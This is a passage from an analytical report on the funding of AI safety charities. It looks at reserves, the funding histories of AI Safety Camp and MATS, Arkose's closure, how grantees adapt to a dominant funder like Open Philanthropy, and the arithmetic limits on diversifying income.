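These figures probably overstate how long the charities could operate. The survey defined months of cash as how long an organization could last on its cash, without excluding restricted money, and 64% of respondents said less than half of their grants and donations were unrestricted. Two-thirds had a separate reserve for emergencies or opportunities, but the share was only 47% among those with budgets under $250,000, a size typical of new AI safety projects.

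The survey can't show whether reserves keep charities open, because only open charities answered it. Tuckman and Chang's theory predicts that reserves do, but tests of it gave mixed results. The case for reserves rests more on arithmetic, since a month of unrestricted reserves gives a charity another month to find money, whatever its funders decide.

A reserve also lasts much longer when a charity loses only part of its income. If Apart had held six months of costs, about $477,400, while spending at the rate in its appeal and continuing to raise $680,000 a year, the reserve would have covered its $274,800 annual shortfall for about 21 months. Apart could have waited for each funder's next round or cut its budget gradually.

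If Apart had saved 10% of its $680,000 income, or $68,000 a year, it would have needed seven years to build a reserve of six months of costs. In practice it would have taken longer, because Apart could not have saved any of the restricted income. A young charity can build a useful reserve only if a funder agrees to pay for one, or if it grows more slowly than its income. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a small research group, publicly asked for $400,000, partly to expand and partly to keep its target of 12 months of reserves.

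### Why funders hesitate

A funder can reasonably object that money in a reserve sits unused. The $477,400 in the example would pay for about a dozen average-sized LTFF grants. The objection is stronger in AI safety than in most fields because many funders expect the next few years to matter most, and would rather pay for research now than for a charity's reserves through 2029.

If nothing goes wrong, a charity still has its reserve, so the funder pays for it only once. A funder could also hold one reserve for several grantees. Suppose ten groups the size of Apart each have a 10% chance in any year of needing six months of emergency money. Ten separate reserves would cost about $4.8 million. If the groups run into trouble independently, no more than three will need help in about 99% of years, so a shared fund of $1.4 million would almost always be enough. The shared fund would have failed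 after FTX collapsed, when many groups needed help at once, and it would not help a group that needs money because the same funder has left. A reserve in the charity's own account protects it in both cases.

The other reason for caution is that funders lose control. A funder that pays for one year at a time can drop a group that does poor work, but it loses that option if it pays for three years at once. A large reserve also lets a weak organization carry on after its funders have lost confidence in it. That independence is partly the purpose of a reserve, since it also lets a good organization disagree with its funders.

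Short grants, however, give the funder less control than they seem to, because it has to judge the work so early. An Apart fellowship can run for more than five months before anyone submits a paper, let alone has one accepted. The funder therefore judges plans and reputation, much as it did the first time, whereas after 17 months it could look at finished work.

A funder that wants to remain free to stop funding a group could decide each year whether to fund the year after next. A group whose work had declined would learn in January 2027 that its money would stop in December 2027, leaving it nearly a year to find another funder or close properly. The funder would pay for up to a year of work it no longer rated highly. A one-year grant avoids that cost, but the group may spend more than half of every year waiting for an answer or preparing to close. A board can plan on the money only if the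 funder's commitment is binding or the money is paid in advance.

SFF has tried matching pledges as a compromise. They made up about 28% of the money it recommended in 2025, and it hoped they would make its grantees' fundraising more robust and independent. A pledge gives a charity a good argument to use with other donors. But the charity can't count the money as runway until those donors give, and a group with only two months left may not have time to find them.

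## Growth and contraction in training programmes: AI Safety Camp and MATS

AI Safety Camp and MATS both prepare newcomers for AI safety research, but their costs differ greatly. AI Safety Camp, which first ran in 2018, is a part-time online programme. Participants work in teams, each under a research lead who proposes the project. The *11th edition* calls for ten hours of work a week. MATS brings its fellows to Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks and pays for housing, meals, travel and a stipend.

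AI Safety Camp's funding case for its tenth edition put the cost of a full programme for 160 people, including small stipends, at $313,000. MATS was then spending about $35,000 per fellow, excluding staff time, so the same amount would have covered about nine fellows. Like Apart's hackathons, AI Safety Camp can take many people at low cost, but it came much closer to closing than MATS did.

### An edition without pay

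After FTX collapsed, AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 in case the estate claimed it, because some of its grants had come from FTX. In June 2023 it reported freezing a year's pay for three staff, which was probably the same money, since three salaries of $7,000 a month come to $252,000 a year. The operations coordinator had to leave, and the two remaining organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, ran the ninth edition in early 2024 as volunteers. They had $99,000 left from SFF, but it was earmarked for participants' stipends.

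That winter, AI Safety Camp's organisers warned in a public post that this might be the last edition, because they had used up their own savings. They needed $28,000 to run a minimal tenth edition. Five donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund, but those offers would lapse unless another $21,000 came in. A slightly better version would cost $58,000, nearly all of it four months' pay for two organisers. The frozen FTX money would have covered four editions at that cost.

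The programme had few large funders left to ask. The same person had evaluated it for both SFF and the LTFF, so his lukewarm opinion counted at both. He was too busy to review it again and guessed that most of its projects would not interest him much. Open Philanthropy had turned down a short application in early 2023 for funding to replace the FTX money. Ellen thought the programme did not fit Open Philanthropy's grant categories, which favoured university courses and programmes that selected "highly talented" young people. Ellen also admitted that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had not helped. These are Ellen's explanations, and Open Philanthropy may have had other reasons.

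Small donors gave enough to keep the organisers in place. In mid-2024 Ellen told them on Manifund that their gifts had "got us out of a pickle". He said he had since found money for back pay and for salaries for the tenth edition, but did not name the source. The tenth edition went ahead in 2025, with stipends only for people from low-income countries.

In its next appeal, AI Safety Camp said that with $15,000 it would not run a full edition, but Ellen and a colleague would each live on a basic income of $18,000 and support ten projects. With $40,000 they could host 25 projects, and with $70,000 they could hire a third organiser and host 35. Stipends for 40 projects would bring the total to $300,000. An undated count on the appeal page shows $45,115 raised. Together with about $21,000 left over from earlier editions, that was enough for the 25-project version, and the programme's website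 listed 27 projects.

| Edition | Year | Size | Money | Main sources | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 2018–23 | 251 people in 74 teams | No yearly totals | Grants, some from FTX | Funded until the 2023 freeze |
| 9 | 2024 | 130 people, 26 projects | $99,000, stipends only | SFF | Shortage, organisers unpaid |
| 10 | 2025 | No figure | Salaries, back pay, a few stipends | Small donors and an unnamed source | Partial recovery |
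| 11 | 2026 | 27 public projects | About $66,000 | Small donors and leftover money | Shortage |
| 12 | Planned | No figure | $126,000 needed, $180,000 with some runway | SFF match and small donors | Still raising money in 2026 |

SFF offered to match donations to the twelfth edition one for one until 31 March 2026. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* set a goal of $90,000, which the match would double to the $180,000 in the table. The page showed no pledges with 41 days left, but people could also donate in other ways. AI Safety Camp wrote in a forum post, apparently a later one, that $50,000 of the $90,000 match remained, which would mean donors had given about $40,000 in those ways.

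The shortage hardly shows in the number of participants. A commenter under the 2024 appeal counted 52 people in the eighth edition, so the unpaid ninth edition was more than twice as large. The programme could grow because, under a new format, research leads chose their own teammates and the organisers no longer had to sort every application. The cuts affected the organisers' pay, support for teams during their projects, and evaluation of the results.

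### MATS and its main funder

MATS grew from 30 fellows and 5 mentors in an early cohort to 60 fellows and 15 mentors after two years, and Open Philanthropy paid for most of it. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)* records $1.0 million for the second cohort. For the third, Open Philanthropy gave $2.0 million to BERI, then MATS's fiscal sponsor, and $1.5 million to AI Safety Support, which helped run the programme.

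MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists its donations by date from 2024, when MATS became a separate charity. The table combines that list with the grants Open Philanthropy published, arranged by the year of the award or payment.

| Year | Fellows per cohort | From Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures | From others | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 in an early cohort | About $5.1M | No total | Growth |
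| 2023 | 60, then 63 in the winter | At least $4.6M | Small donors added 8.5 winter places | Growth, with money short of plans |
| 2024 | No figure | About $6.4M | About $2.2M | Short in spring, funded by summer |
| 2025 | 100 | About $20.0M | About $0.9M | Expansion |
| 2026 | 120 in the summer, and a new autumn cohort | No total yet | No total yet | Expansion |

In 2024, MATS received $2.2 million from funders other than Open Philanthropy, including $1.5 million from BERI. Much of BERI's contribution probably came from Open Philanthropy, which had recently given BERI $2.6 million for MATS. Open Philanthropy's share of MATS's 2024 income was at least 74%, and up to 92% if it supplied all of BERI's contribution. In 2025 its share was 96%, which gives an HHI by funder of about 0.92. The other donors' $880,000 would have paid for about 21 extra fellows at MATS's current price per fellow, leaving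 nothing for staff.

MATS soon adjusted its plans whenever support from its main funder, Open Philanthropy, changed. In late 2023 or early 2024, MATS had a grant that covered its running costs for a year but not another cohort. By spring it was telling donors that it expected less money than it wanted for the summer cohort. It planned to accept 3% to 5% of its 1,220 applicants, or 37 to 61 people, and hoped to announce more mentors as money arrived. In May and June, Open Philanthropy approved about $5.8 million for the summer and winter cohorts (*AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, 2024; *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, 2024). MATS then announced that the summer cohort was fully funded.

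Growth since then has been much larger. MATS received $4.6 million from Good Ventures in May 2025 and $15.5 million from Coefficient Giving between July and September. Before the 2026 programmes, Ryan Kidd wrote for MATS that it was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and planned to have 120 fellows in each summer and winter cohort and add an autumn cohort. According to Longterm Wiki, the summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and the first autumn cohort began on 28 September. MATS described this as a move to three fellowships a year.

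MATS's size depended on mentors as well as money, but mentors were plentiful, with 78 applying for the winter of 2024–25. Coefficient Giving's grants presumably also reflected what MATS asked for. Still, a programme that gets 96% of its income from one source can't expand much without that source's agreement.

### Why places swing more than money

A training programme has to promise places before it knows how many it can fund. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 fellowship on 6 September 2026, for a start on 19 January. It needs those four and a half months to choose fellows, find them housing and allow time for the visas some of them need. A programme on the same schedule that relied on SFF's main 2026 round would have had to advertise its places, and perhaps book rooms, before learning whether it would get a grant.

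Once a programme has hired its staff and signed its leases, it has to absorb any change in income by changing the number of places it offers. Suppose a programme spends $2.1 million on staff and offices and another $2.1 million on 60 fellows at $35,000 each. If its income falls by 20%, or $840,000, and it can't cut staff or rent in time, it loses 24 places, or 40% of the total. Likewise, a 20% rise pays for 24 more fellows if the staff can handle them. A moderate change in funding may therefore affect the number of fellows more than the funder expects.

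Cutting staff instead causes problems later. Ellen argued in the 2025 appeal that if the organisers left for other jobs, somebody would have to rebuild AI Safety Camp from scratch when money returned, which would cost more than keeping it running. He was asking for salaries at the time, but what happened in 2023 supports his argument, because the programme lost its operations coordinator and the other two took on the work without pay.

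Evidence about whether the training worked arrives too late to make funding decisions more stable. A fellow who starts at MATS in January 2027 finishes in April and may then get an extension of 6 to 12 months. If the extension lasts a full year, MATS will have started three more cohorts before anyone knows what job that fellow found. Funders therefore have to judge each new cohort by its mentors, its applicants, the programme's reputation, and the results of earlier fellows who trained when the programme was different.

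### One set of funders for training and jobs

Unlike most charities, training programmes depend on their funders in two ways. The funders pay for the training, and they also fund many of the organizations that hire the graduates.

Training programmes and the projects that come out of them can share funders. AI Safety Camp's 2025 appeal lists about $1.4 million in grants to projects that started at the camp. SFF, which had paid for the camp's own stipends, gave about 52% of this. The LTFF gave 13%, and Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave about 15% each. One of the camp's projects became AI Standards Lab, which has also received SFF funding. MATS named six funders that had supported its graduates' independent research. Four of them (Open Philanthropy, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Manifund and the Foresight Institute) are also MATS donors.

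MATS argued that a possible shortage of jobs would be eased by its graduates founding organizations that would hire others. That helps only if those organizations find funding. One that MATS listed, the Center for AI Policy, closed in 2025 for lack of money.

The number of jobs can fall even if no funder cuts funding. Suppose AI safety organizations employ 400 people and lose 10% of them every year, while training programmes produce 100 graduates.

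| Change in employers' budgets | New posts | Posts to refill | Openings for 100 graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Up 10% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| No change | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Down 10% | −40 | 40 | 0 |

The number of job openings depends on how fast employers' budgets grow, while training places depend on the size of the programmes' budgets. If budgets that were growing by 20% a year stop growing, openings fall by two-thirds, even though every employer and programme has the same income as the year before. A funder that then also cuts the programmes' funding would reduce places for newcomers just as the last cohort of graduates was looking for work.

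Rapid growth in funding can cause the opposite mismatch, where programmes produce graduates before research groups have posts for them. A programme with thousands of applicants can fill a cohort within months, but a research group needs senior staff to supervise new hires.

### Where the graduates went

The events of 2023 fit this account only in part. AI Safety Camp lost funding for salaries while the LTFF was short of money, so newcomers had fewer supported routes into the field and fewer grants to apply for afterwards. But MATS did not shrink. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report 63 fellows in winter 2023–24. MATS found that by the end of the programme, these fellows saw funding as a bigger obstacle to a career in the field and most other obstacles as smaller. That looks more like too many graduates for the available money than a joint contraction.

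The most useful figures on jobs come from fellows who took a MATS extension in spring 2024. MATS reported on them in December of that year:

| Situation | Share |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% |
| Studying for a doctorate | 22% |
| No employment found | 17% |
| At a technical safety organization | 6% |
| Building skills in industry | 6% |

Altogether, 61% were working full time on AI safety, and another 22% did some safety work. If the percentages cover all 36 extension fellows, about 12 were independent researchers and two had joined technical safety organizations. Independent researchers usually need grants, often from the funders that support the training, so much of the 61% working full time could lose their funding after one bad grant round.

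Other surveys suggest better outcomes. In MATS's 2024 survey of former fellows, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first interview. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, according to MATS. That would be about a third of all respondents, though some of the others had not been looking for a job. According to Kidd's summary, 80% of those who graduated before 2025 worked on AI safety. According to the 2026 announcement, 75% of those who graduated before 2026 worked on AI safety or security.

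The drop from 80% to 75% could be an early sign that training is growing faster than the number of jobs. If about 200 of the 446 graduates Kidd counted finished in 2025, and the share among older graduates stayed at 80%, roughly 69% of the newer ones were working in the field. But recent graduates have had less time to find work, and some were probably still on extensions. MATS says that more than 80% of those who apply for an extension get one, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. Extensions give graduates more time to look for jobs, which also delays any evidence of a shortage.

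By the time of its 2025 appeal, AI Safety Camp knew of 43 jobs its participants had taken in the field and 10 organizations they had founded. About 380 people had taken part in the first nine editions, or roughly nine for every job. The count misses participants the organisers lost touch with, and many were students or had jobs when they joined. The camp hired Arb Research to assess its impact, and an early estimate put the cost of each new AI safety researcher at $12,000 to $30,000.

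These figures cannot establish what the training itself achieved. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. It warns that successful and engaged graduates were more likely to answer, and that respondents' opinions of how much MATS helped are not a controlled estimate. MATS accepted only a few percent of applicants, so many fellows might have entered the field anyway. Comparing the people it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected would give much better evidence. Testing double dependence would also require records of who pays each graduate's salary and how many posts were open each year.

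Employers that don't rely on the field's usual funders weaken the double dependence. MATS graduates have gone to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute, none of which depends on Coefficient Giving for its payroll, so they can keep hiring when philanthropic money is short. AI Safety Camp's organisers would see some of these hires as a loss, since they consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance.

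### Whether the swings were sound

Some of these changes may have been good decisions. The field does not need a fixed number of trainees, and AI Safety Camp said in its 2025 appeal that the main shortages had moved to salary funding and management. A funder that sees too few jobs for graduates should probably put additional money into jobs. A funder that pays for both training and jobs can also notice the mismatch more easily than two funders that rarely talk.

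Funders could also have had good reasons to prefer MATS. A commenter on the 2024 appeal thought there was a better than 30% chance that funders had rejected AI Safety Camp in its current form for a good reason. He said that MATS attracted stronger people and that the camp's recent editions had produced few papers. Linsefors replied that the camp was meant for people MATS would miss, some of whom later got into MATS, and that most of its value lay in what participants learned. The donor who gave €5,000 said he might never have entered the field without the camp. By the organisers' count, six former participants worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and two of them had co-founded it. These cases are impressive, but the camp had trained hundreds of people by then, so a few successes can't show what it adds on average.

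Stipends were the easiest part of AI Safety Camp's budget for funders to refuse. In the comments under *We don't want to post again* (Remmelt, 2025), Linsefors calculated that they made up 76% of the cost of a fully funded eleventh edition. *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising* argues that plenty of motivated people would take part without them. The organisers seem to have partly agreed, since they put salaries first in every budget. But without stipends, participants who need the money would drop out, and the camp has tried to reach people outside the main hubs.

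MATS's expansion was also reasonable. Applicants and mentors far outnumbered its places, and Coefficient Giving's commitments to safety work were growing several times over, so employers would need more people. But MATS interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that employers were extremely selective. It concluded that this kept promising candidates out, and that AI automation was raising the standard further. More graduates solve that problem only if they are the kind employers want, which may be why MATS has added tracks for founders and field-builders.

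The FTX freeze is harder to defend as a response to changing needs. AI Safety Camp lost its salaries because one donor's money might have to be returned. Nobody had decided in 2023 that the field needed less introductory training. A funder that wanted less training could have shrunk the programme without risking its closure. In the 2025 appeal, $36,000 would have kept two organisers for a year, less than a third of the expected cost of a basic edition a year later. MATS could not pause so cheaply, because it has offices in two cities, a much larger budget and one funder paying for nearly all of it.

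## Arkose and the question of adapting to a funder's priorities

Arkose also tried to bring people into AI safety. Unlike MATS and AI Safety Camp, it looked for people who already had careers in machine learning, such as professors and research engineers, and its main service was a single one-to-one call. Arkose reported 311 calls between December 2023 and June 2025, averaging 37 minutes. On the calls, staff explained the risks of advanced AI, discussed safety research close to the person's own field, and suggested jobs, grants and other next steps. After the call, 114 people set goals that Arkose checked on later.

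Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money. Over the previous year it had applied to all the major funders of its kind of work and several minor ones. It chose to close rather than try to redesign its programme around what funders seemed to want, because it had little money left and had received little or no feedback.

### What Arkose could learn from the refusals

Arkose's results were promising, but a funder could reasonably doubt them. About half of the people it spoke to gave feedback straight after the call, and 78% of those, or about 41% of everyone it spoke to, said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Arkose had published a breakdown after its first 161 calls, based on 86 responses. Of those 86 people, 53 thought the call had sped them up by three months or less, 12 thought it had done so by three to twelve months, and 3 reported a significant change of direction.

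Arkose thought speeding up a professor by one to three months was a great outcome. A sceptic could reply that people tend to be generous just after a friendly conversation, and that many might have made the same move a little later. Arkose also surveyed people after six months but, to protect their privacy, didn't publish individual success stories.

The calls were cheap by the field's standards. Arkose asked for at least $200,000 on Manifund, which, with its remaining money, would pay for a year and 300 to 800 more calls, or roughly $250 to $670 of new money per call. By Arkose's assessment, 46% of the researchers it had reached by email had known nothing about AI safety beforehand. One reader offered $8,000 if the appeal came close to its target.

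In the same forum appeal, Arkose said several funders had told it that it was close to meeting their standard. This can be consistent with its later complaint about feedback, since a funder can say that an application nearly succeeded without saying what was missing. Arkose guessed that funders worried a clumsy approach might put senior researchers off the field. If so, it could have changed its emails or recruited a professor to make the calls, but those changes would not have helped if funders thought the calls achieved too little. Arkose had only weeks of money left, so it couldn't test a new design and then wait months for another decision.

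### Selection, adaptation and attrition

A field's work can come to match a large funder's priorities through selection, adaptation, or attrition. In selection, the funder chooses groups that already do the work it wants. In adaptation, groups change their work to fit. In attrition, groups that do not fit run out of money and close.

These can look the same from outside. Suppose a field has 200 researchers, half testing AI models and half working on theory, and its main funder prefers testing.

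| What happens | Researchers testing models | Researchers on theory | Share testing models | People who changed topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 50% | – |
| Selection: groups that test models get grants and hire | 300 | 100 | 75% | 0 |
| Adaptation: half of the theorists switch | 150 | 50 | 75% | 50 |
| Attrition: two-thirds of the theorists leave the field | 100 | 33 | 75% | 0 |

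An observer who knew only that the share had risen from 50% to 75% could not tell which of these had happened. The difference matters because theory is no worse off under selection, but loses half its researchers under adaptation and most of them under attrition. All three probably happen together. Researchers might also start testing models because the models have become more capable and there is more to test. An observer could check for that by seeing whether groups that take no money from the funder also started testing models.

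Better records would help distinguish selection, adaptation and attrition. To detect selection, a researcher would need a list of the funder's applicants, including those it refused, and a description of what each was doing before it applied. To detect adaptation, the researcher could check whether a group's staff had dropped earlier plans for something the funder had asked for, and ask the group's leaders why they changed. Detecting attrition would require a list of groups that had closed and what they worked on.

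Arkose's closure is a fairly clear case of attrition because Arkose publicly explained its decision. It is less clear what the funders were selecting for. They may have preferred other ways of recruiting people, or liked the idea but doubted this team's version of it. Other closures are harder to interpret. *Shutting down AI Safety Support* announced the end of a group that helped newcomers navigate the field. In the comments, one person asked which factors other than funding had contributed. Another replied that, as far as he knew, lack of money was the only reason, and added that such a group is hard to restart because unpaid staff move on.

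### Resource dependence and mission drift

Resource dependence theory holds that whoever controls an organization's resources has power over it, and it predicts that groups in Arkose's position will adapt. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, explained organizations' behavior mainly by outside constraints, including how concentrated and how available their resources are. In their view, as Tremblay-Boire (2014) summarizes it in *Change Can Be Good*, it is a mistake to define an organization by its mission, and organizations will change their goals and take on unrelated activities whenever they must to survive.

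Arkose did not adapt to its funder's priorities. Its staff seem to have cared more about the particular work than about keeping the organization alive, and they could look for other jobs. One exception does not refute a general tendency, but resource dependence theory is only useful if it predicts which groups will adapt and how far. Making a prediction that could turn out wrong is harder than observing that a charity depends on its funders. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) discusses the criticism that the theory has become little more than an appealing metaphor, and cites Pfeffer's own introduction to the 2003 edition of *The External Control of Organizations*.

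Tremblay-Boire distinguishes two forms of mission drift, the diversion of an organization's money and activities away from its formal goals. In programmatic drift, a charity takes on programmes outside its mission to stay solvent. In administrative drift, fundraising and reporting take time and money that should go to programmes. She expects a charity with one or two institutional funders to risk programmatic drift, because a funder can press it to change its work, and a charity with many funders to risk administrative drift, because each one wants its own applications and reports.

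### What charities did when funders wanted something else

Few studies follow individual charities through a change in a funder's priorities. AbouAssi (2012), in *Hands in the Pockets of Mercurial Donors*, followed four environmental groups in Lebanon. All four worked in the same region, had budgets of about $100,000 a year, and had dealt with several donors for at least 12 years. The same two foreign government aid agencies had funded each of them. AbouAssi used documents and interviews to trace how each group responded to each agency over four funding cycles from the early 1990s, which gives 32 observations. The responses to one agency were as follows.

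| The agency's aim | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural development | Reforestation | Research on farming and the environment | Tree planting and clean-ups | Irrigation |
| Welfare services | Jobs making goods from recycled materials | Nothing | Services for older people | Nothing |
| Good governance | Environmental advocacy | Nothing | Citizenship | Citizenship |
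| Democracy | Public involvement in environmental decisions | Nothing | Voting choices | Young people's part in elections |

Group 1 mostly negotiated, and found an environmental project that fitted each new aim. Group 2 stopped applying. Groups 3 and 4 chose projects to suit the available funding. After the first cycle, they ran eight projects for the two agencies, seven of which had no obvious connection to the environment. Groups 1 and 2 ran six, all environmental. A representative of Group 4 said the group had seen other organizations taking the money and decided to do the same to sustain its programmes.

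AbouAssi borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for unhappy customers, who can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and added "adjustment" for a deliberate decision to change course. Of the four groups studied, the two with more varied donors adjusted less. That fits resource dependence theory, but the sample is small, and those two groups still behaved differently from each other. AbouAssi thought that a group's connections to donors might explain some of this.

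AbouAssi's dissertation, also called *Hands in the Pockets of Mercurial Donors*, tested the idea on environmental groups in Lebanon using a statistical model and maps of their networks. Groups were more likely to adjust when a donor's money was more critical to them and their funding was more concentrated. Dependence had no effect on whether a group negotiated or left, but groups at the centre of the network were more likely to negotiate. This suggests that a second funder helps a group refuse a change it dislikes, and that good contacts help it persuade the funder to reconsider.

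The published record can also hide adaptation. Experts told AbouAssi about groups that claimed to have given up a donor's money while their members applied for it through a newly registered organization. Such a group would appear in the records to have left the donor.

In the second half of 2011, Tremblay-Boire contacted 52 Canadian charities picked at random from the government's register, excluding religious ones. Of these, 15 said that at least one funder had tried to impose an activity or change an existing one. Only three complied, and one of those went back to its old structure when the change did not work. The others said they had negotiated or refused, though few charities like to admit giving in. Her paper is an unpublished draft, and her sample could not include charities that had refused a funder and then closed. Charities that guessed what a funder wanted and offered it unasked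 would not have been among the 15.

#### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The best-known historical example is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which began a large campaign against lynching in 1916. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Exploring the Problem of Black Movement Capture by White-Dominated Philanthropy*, by 1925 it was badly short of money and had no prospect of a big donor for that work. The Garland Fund, a foundation, then offered the largest grant the NAACP had ever received, for civil rights in education. Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that funders used their financial leverage to redirect the organization's agenda, and calls this movement capture.

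Witt (2020), in *The Radicals' Fund*, gives a more favorable account of the same grant-making. He credits the Garland Fund with setting in motion the early stages of the lawsuits that led a quarter of a century later to *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. Both accounts can be right, because the education campaign succeeded and still took effort away from a problem that the NAACP had put first. A grant can change an organization's agenda and do a great deal of good, so a good outcome does not show whether the organization would have chosen the work itself.

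### Changes of agenda in AI safety

The agenda changes that AI safety groups have described in public are mostly cuts. Lightcone did less work on grantmaking software in 2025 because it could not afford more. The Center for AI Policy tried to move part of its work into a new charity, but that changed its legal form more than its aims. AI Safety Camp kept its open format even though one of its organisers believed Open Philanthropy preferred programmes for people it considered highly talented. None of these groups started a new line of research because a funder asked for one.

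Apart Research has come closest to discussing the choice openly. During its 2025 campaign, its leaders wrote that to be easy to fund, they should arguably concentrate on research agendas that already attracted attention and had open calls for proposals. They said this would go against their strategy of exploring agendas that few others work on. They also said that groups with a single technical agenda found it easier to raise money. Apart did change topics over the years. Many of its early papers were about the inner workings of AI models, which its leaders attributed to a former research director's interests.

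Without that explanation, an outsider might have linked the change to a funder's announcement. An outsider could similarly link Apart's April 2026 biosecurity hackathon to Coefficient Giving, which was expanding its work on AI and biosecurity that year. But many people had become more worried about AI and biological weapons by then, and Apart could have chosen the topic for the same reasons as the funder.

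There are also second-hand reports of pressure. In a 2024 comment he labelled speculative, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone wrote that his sense was that FAR.AI had been unhappy with Open Philanthropy for pushing it towards recruiting and training people and away from research it thought important. Habryka had his own dispute with Open Philanthropy. His claim could be checked against FAR.AI's applications and the funder's replies, which would show who proposed the training work, and when.

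Habryka also argued that a funder can influence grantees without asking for anything, because those that notice what it likes will keep their funding and the others will gradually lose it. That would leave no letter or grant condition as evidence, and outsiders could not distinguish it from the funder choosing groups that already shared its priorities. A group might not even be sure whether it had changed its mind or adapted to the funder's preferences.

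Mission statements are easier to check than motives, because old versions of a group's website often survive in archives. But the statements tend to change after the work does. One of AbouAssi's interviewees said that his group had deliberately broadened its work and now needed to broaden its mission statement to match. A mission statement revised after a grant may therefore describe a decision the group made before it applied.

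### The funder's account

In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about its decisions. Writing as lukeprog (2024), in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he said that the team, like most funders, turned down the vast majority of opportunities it came across, for many different reasons. He added that people could not infer the reason from a refusal alone, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often the team thought the work was good but had other priorities that quarter or was not the right funder for it. If a strong proposal suited another donor better, the team would recommend it to that donor.

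Muehlhauser also rejected the idea that grantees had to agree with Open Philanthropy. It had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Its grantees often argued with one another over policy and sometimes pushed for nearly opposite measures. He said that most of its money in this area went to developing people's skills and to basic research, and that its AI staff spent almost no time promoting particular policies themselves.

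This is reasonable evidence that Open Philanthropy does not demand conformity within the fields it funds, but weaker evidence about where those fields end. Habryka said several Open Philanthropy staff had told him that a group could lose its whole grant for doing any work in certain areas. Suppose a group has a budget of $2 million, half of it from one funder, and spends $100,000 on a project the funder dislikes. If the funder declines to pay only for that project, the group has to find $100,000 elsewhere. If the funder withdraws completely, keeping the project costs the group $1 million. Faced with that loss, a director might drop the project even if it was the best thing the group did.

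Open Philanthropy does not seem to have applied such a rule to everyone. It kept supporting other parts of Rethink Priorities after Good Ventures left some of the fields the group worked in. But uncertainty about whether the rule applies may matter as much to a grantee as the rule itself, because a group that can't tell whether a small project puts its whole grant at risk has a reason to avoid the project.

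Muehlhauser and Habryka also disagreed about why so few conservative-leaning groups worked on AI policy. Muehlhauser said promising groups were scarce, even though his team had looked for them for years and other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions. Habryka thought that Good Ventures' limited interest in such work reduced the money available and gave founders a strong reason not to start these groups. Either explanation would result in few applicants. One way to find out would be to ask people who had considered founding such a group why they didn't.

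### When the funder is right

A grantmaker who has read hundreds of proposals may know more about some questions than the applicant. If five groups plan to build the same test for AI models, only the funder is likely to see all five plans, and telling the groups would help them avoid duplicating work. Open Philanthropy's criticism of the Center for AI Policy's lobbying might have helped the group if it had come a year earlier.

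Open calls for proposals are meant to change what people propose. Before opening one, Open Philanthropy's technical safety staff said they had been surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects they found. A researcher who answers such a call with a project she would not otherwise have thought of has adapted to the funder, and may be glad she did. A staff member on another Open Philanthropy team noted that many of the projects funded through one of its calls resembled the examples on the call's web page. Applicants may have copied the examples, or the funder may have described work people were already doing.

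Grantees also know things that funders do not. Tremblay-Boire cites a funder that judged housing charities by whether they developed affordable homes. One grantee explained that minor repairs to existing homes would do more good in its neighbourhood. She also imagines a foundation that encourages a successful food bank to start career counselling, because unemployment is why people need the food. The suggestion is sensible, but it would take staff and money away from the food bank, and somebody has to judge whether the new service is worth that loss.

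The form of the grant can help distinguish advice from pressure. A food bank that receives general support and then starts a counselling service has probably been persuaded, because it could have ignored the suggestion and kept the money. If the grant pays only for counselling, the food bank's decision is weak evidence of what it believes. Another sign is whether the service continues after the grant ends, although a charity may have to close a service it values if nobody will pay for it.

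Funders have reason not to explain their preferences in detail, because applicants would then match them in the next round, making it harder to tell who believes in the work. Detailed replies also take time and invite arguments. But if a funder says nothing, groups like Arkose don't learn what to improve, so a policy meant to avoid adaptation may cause more attrition.

It would often be enough for a funder to tell a rejected group, in one sentence, whether its main doubt was about the topic, the plan or the team. This feedback would have been most useful to Arkose a year before it closed, when it still had time to act.

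## FAR.AI, METR and Epoch AI: the costs of widening the funding base

In AbouAssi's research, charities with more varied funding were less likely to change their work to suit a donor. FAR.AI, METR and Epoch AI have all found money beyond Coefficient Giving. FAR.AI combines grants from several funders. METR has found donors outside the field and refuses payment from AI companies. Epoch AI supplements its grants with paid research, some of it for the companies whose models it measures.

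### How many groups can diversify

Open Philanthropy's large share of the available funding limits how many other groups could do the same. One estimate for 2023 put giving across the whole effective altruism movement at about $778 million, of which Open Philanthropy provided $691 million, or 89%. If grantees had no other income, it also provided 89% of their combined budgets. A group that took only 40% from it would then have left less outside money for the others, and some of them must have taken more than 89%.

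Suppose the main funder provides a share s of all the money, and some groups cap its share of their income at c. Those groups need at least 1 − c of their income from other funders, who provide only 1 − s of the total. The groups can therefore receive at most (1 − s)/(1 − c) of all the money. The table applies this limit to the 2023 estimate and to the AI safety estimates in the funder table near the start.

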